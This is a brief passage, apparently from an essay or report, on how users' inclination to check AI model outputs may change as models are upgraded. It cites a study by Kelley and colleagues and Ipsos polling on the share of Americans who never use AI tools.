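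Finally, the model can change between uses, so an error made by last year's model is weaker evidence about this year's. A user who checks less after an upgrade may be responding sensibly, or may be assuming an improvement that does not extend to their own tasks. Kelley and colleagues note that people may become more or less inclined to check as models improve and mistakes become rarer or more subtle. The answers in their study date from May 2025, and both the models and their users have changed since. They cite Ipsos polling in which the share of Americans who said they never used AI tools fell from 26 percent in November 2025 to 17 percent in April 2026.
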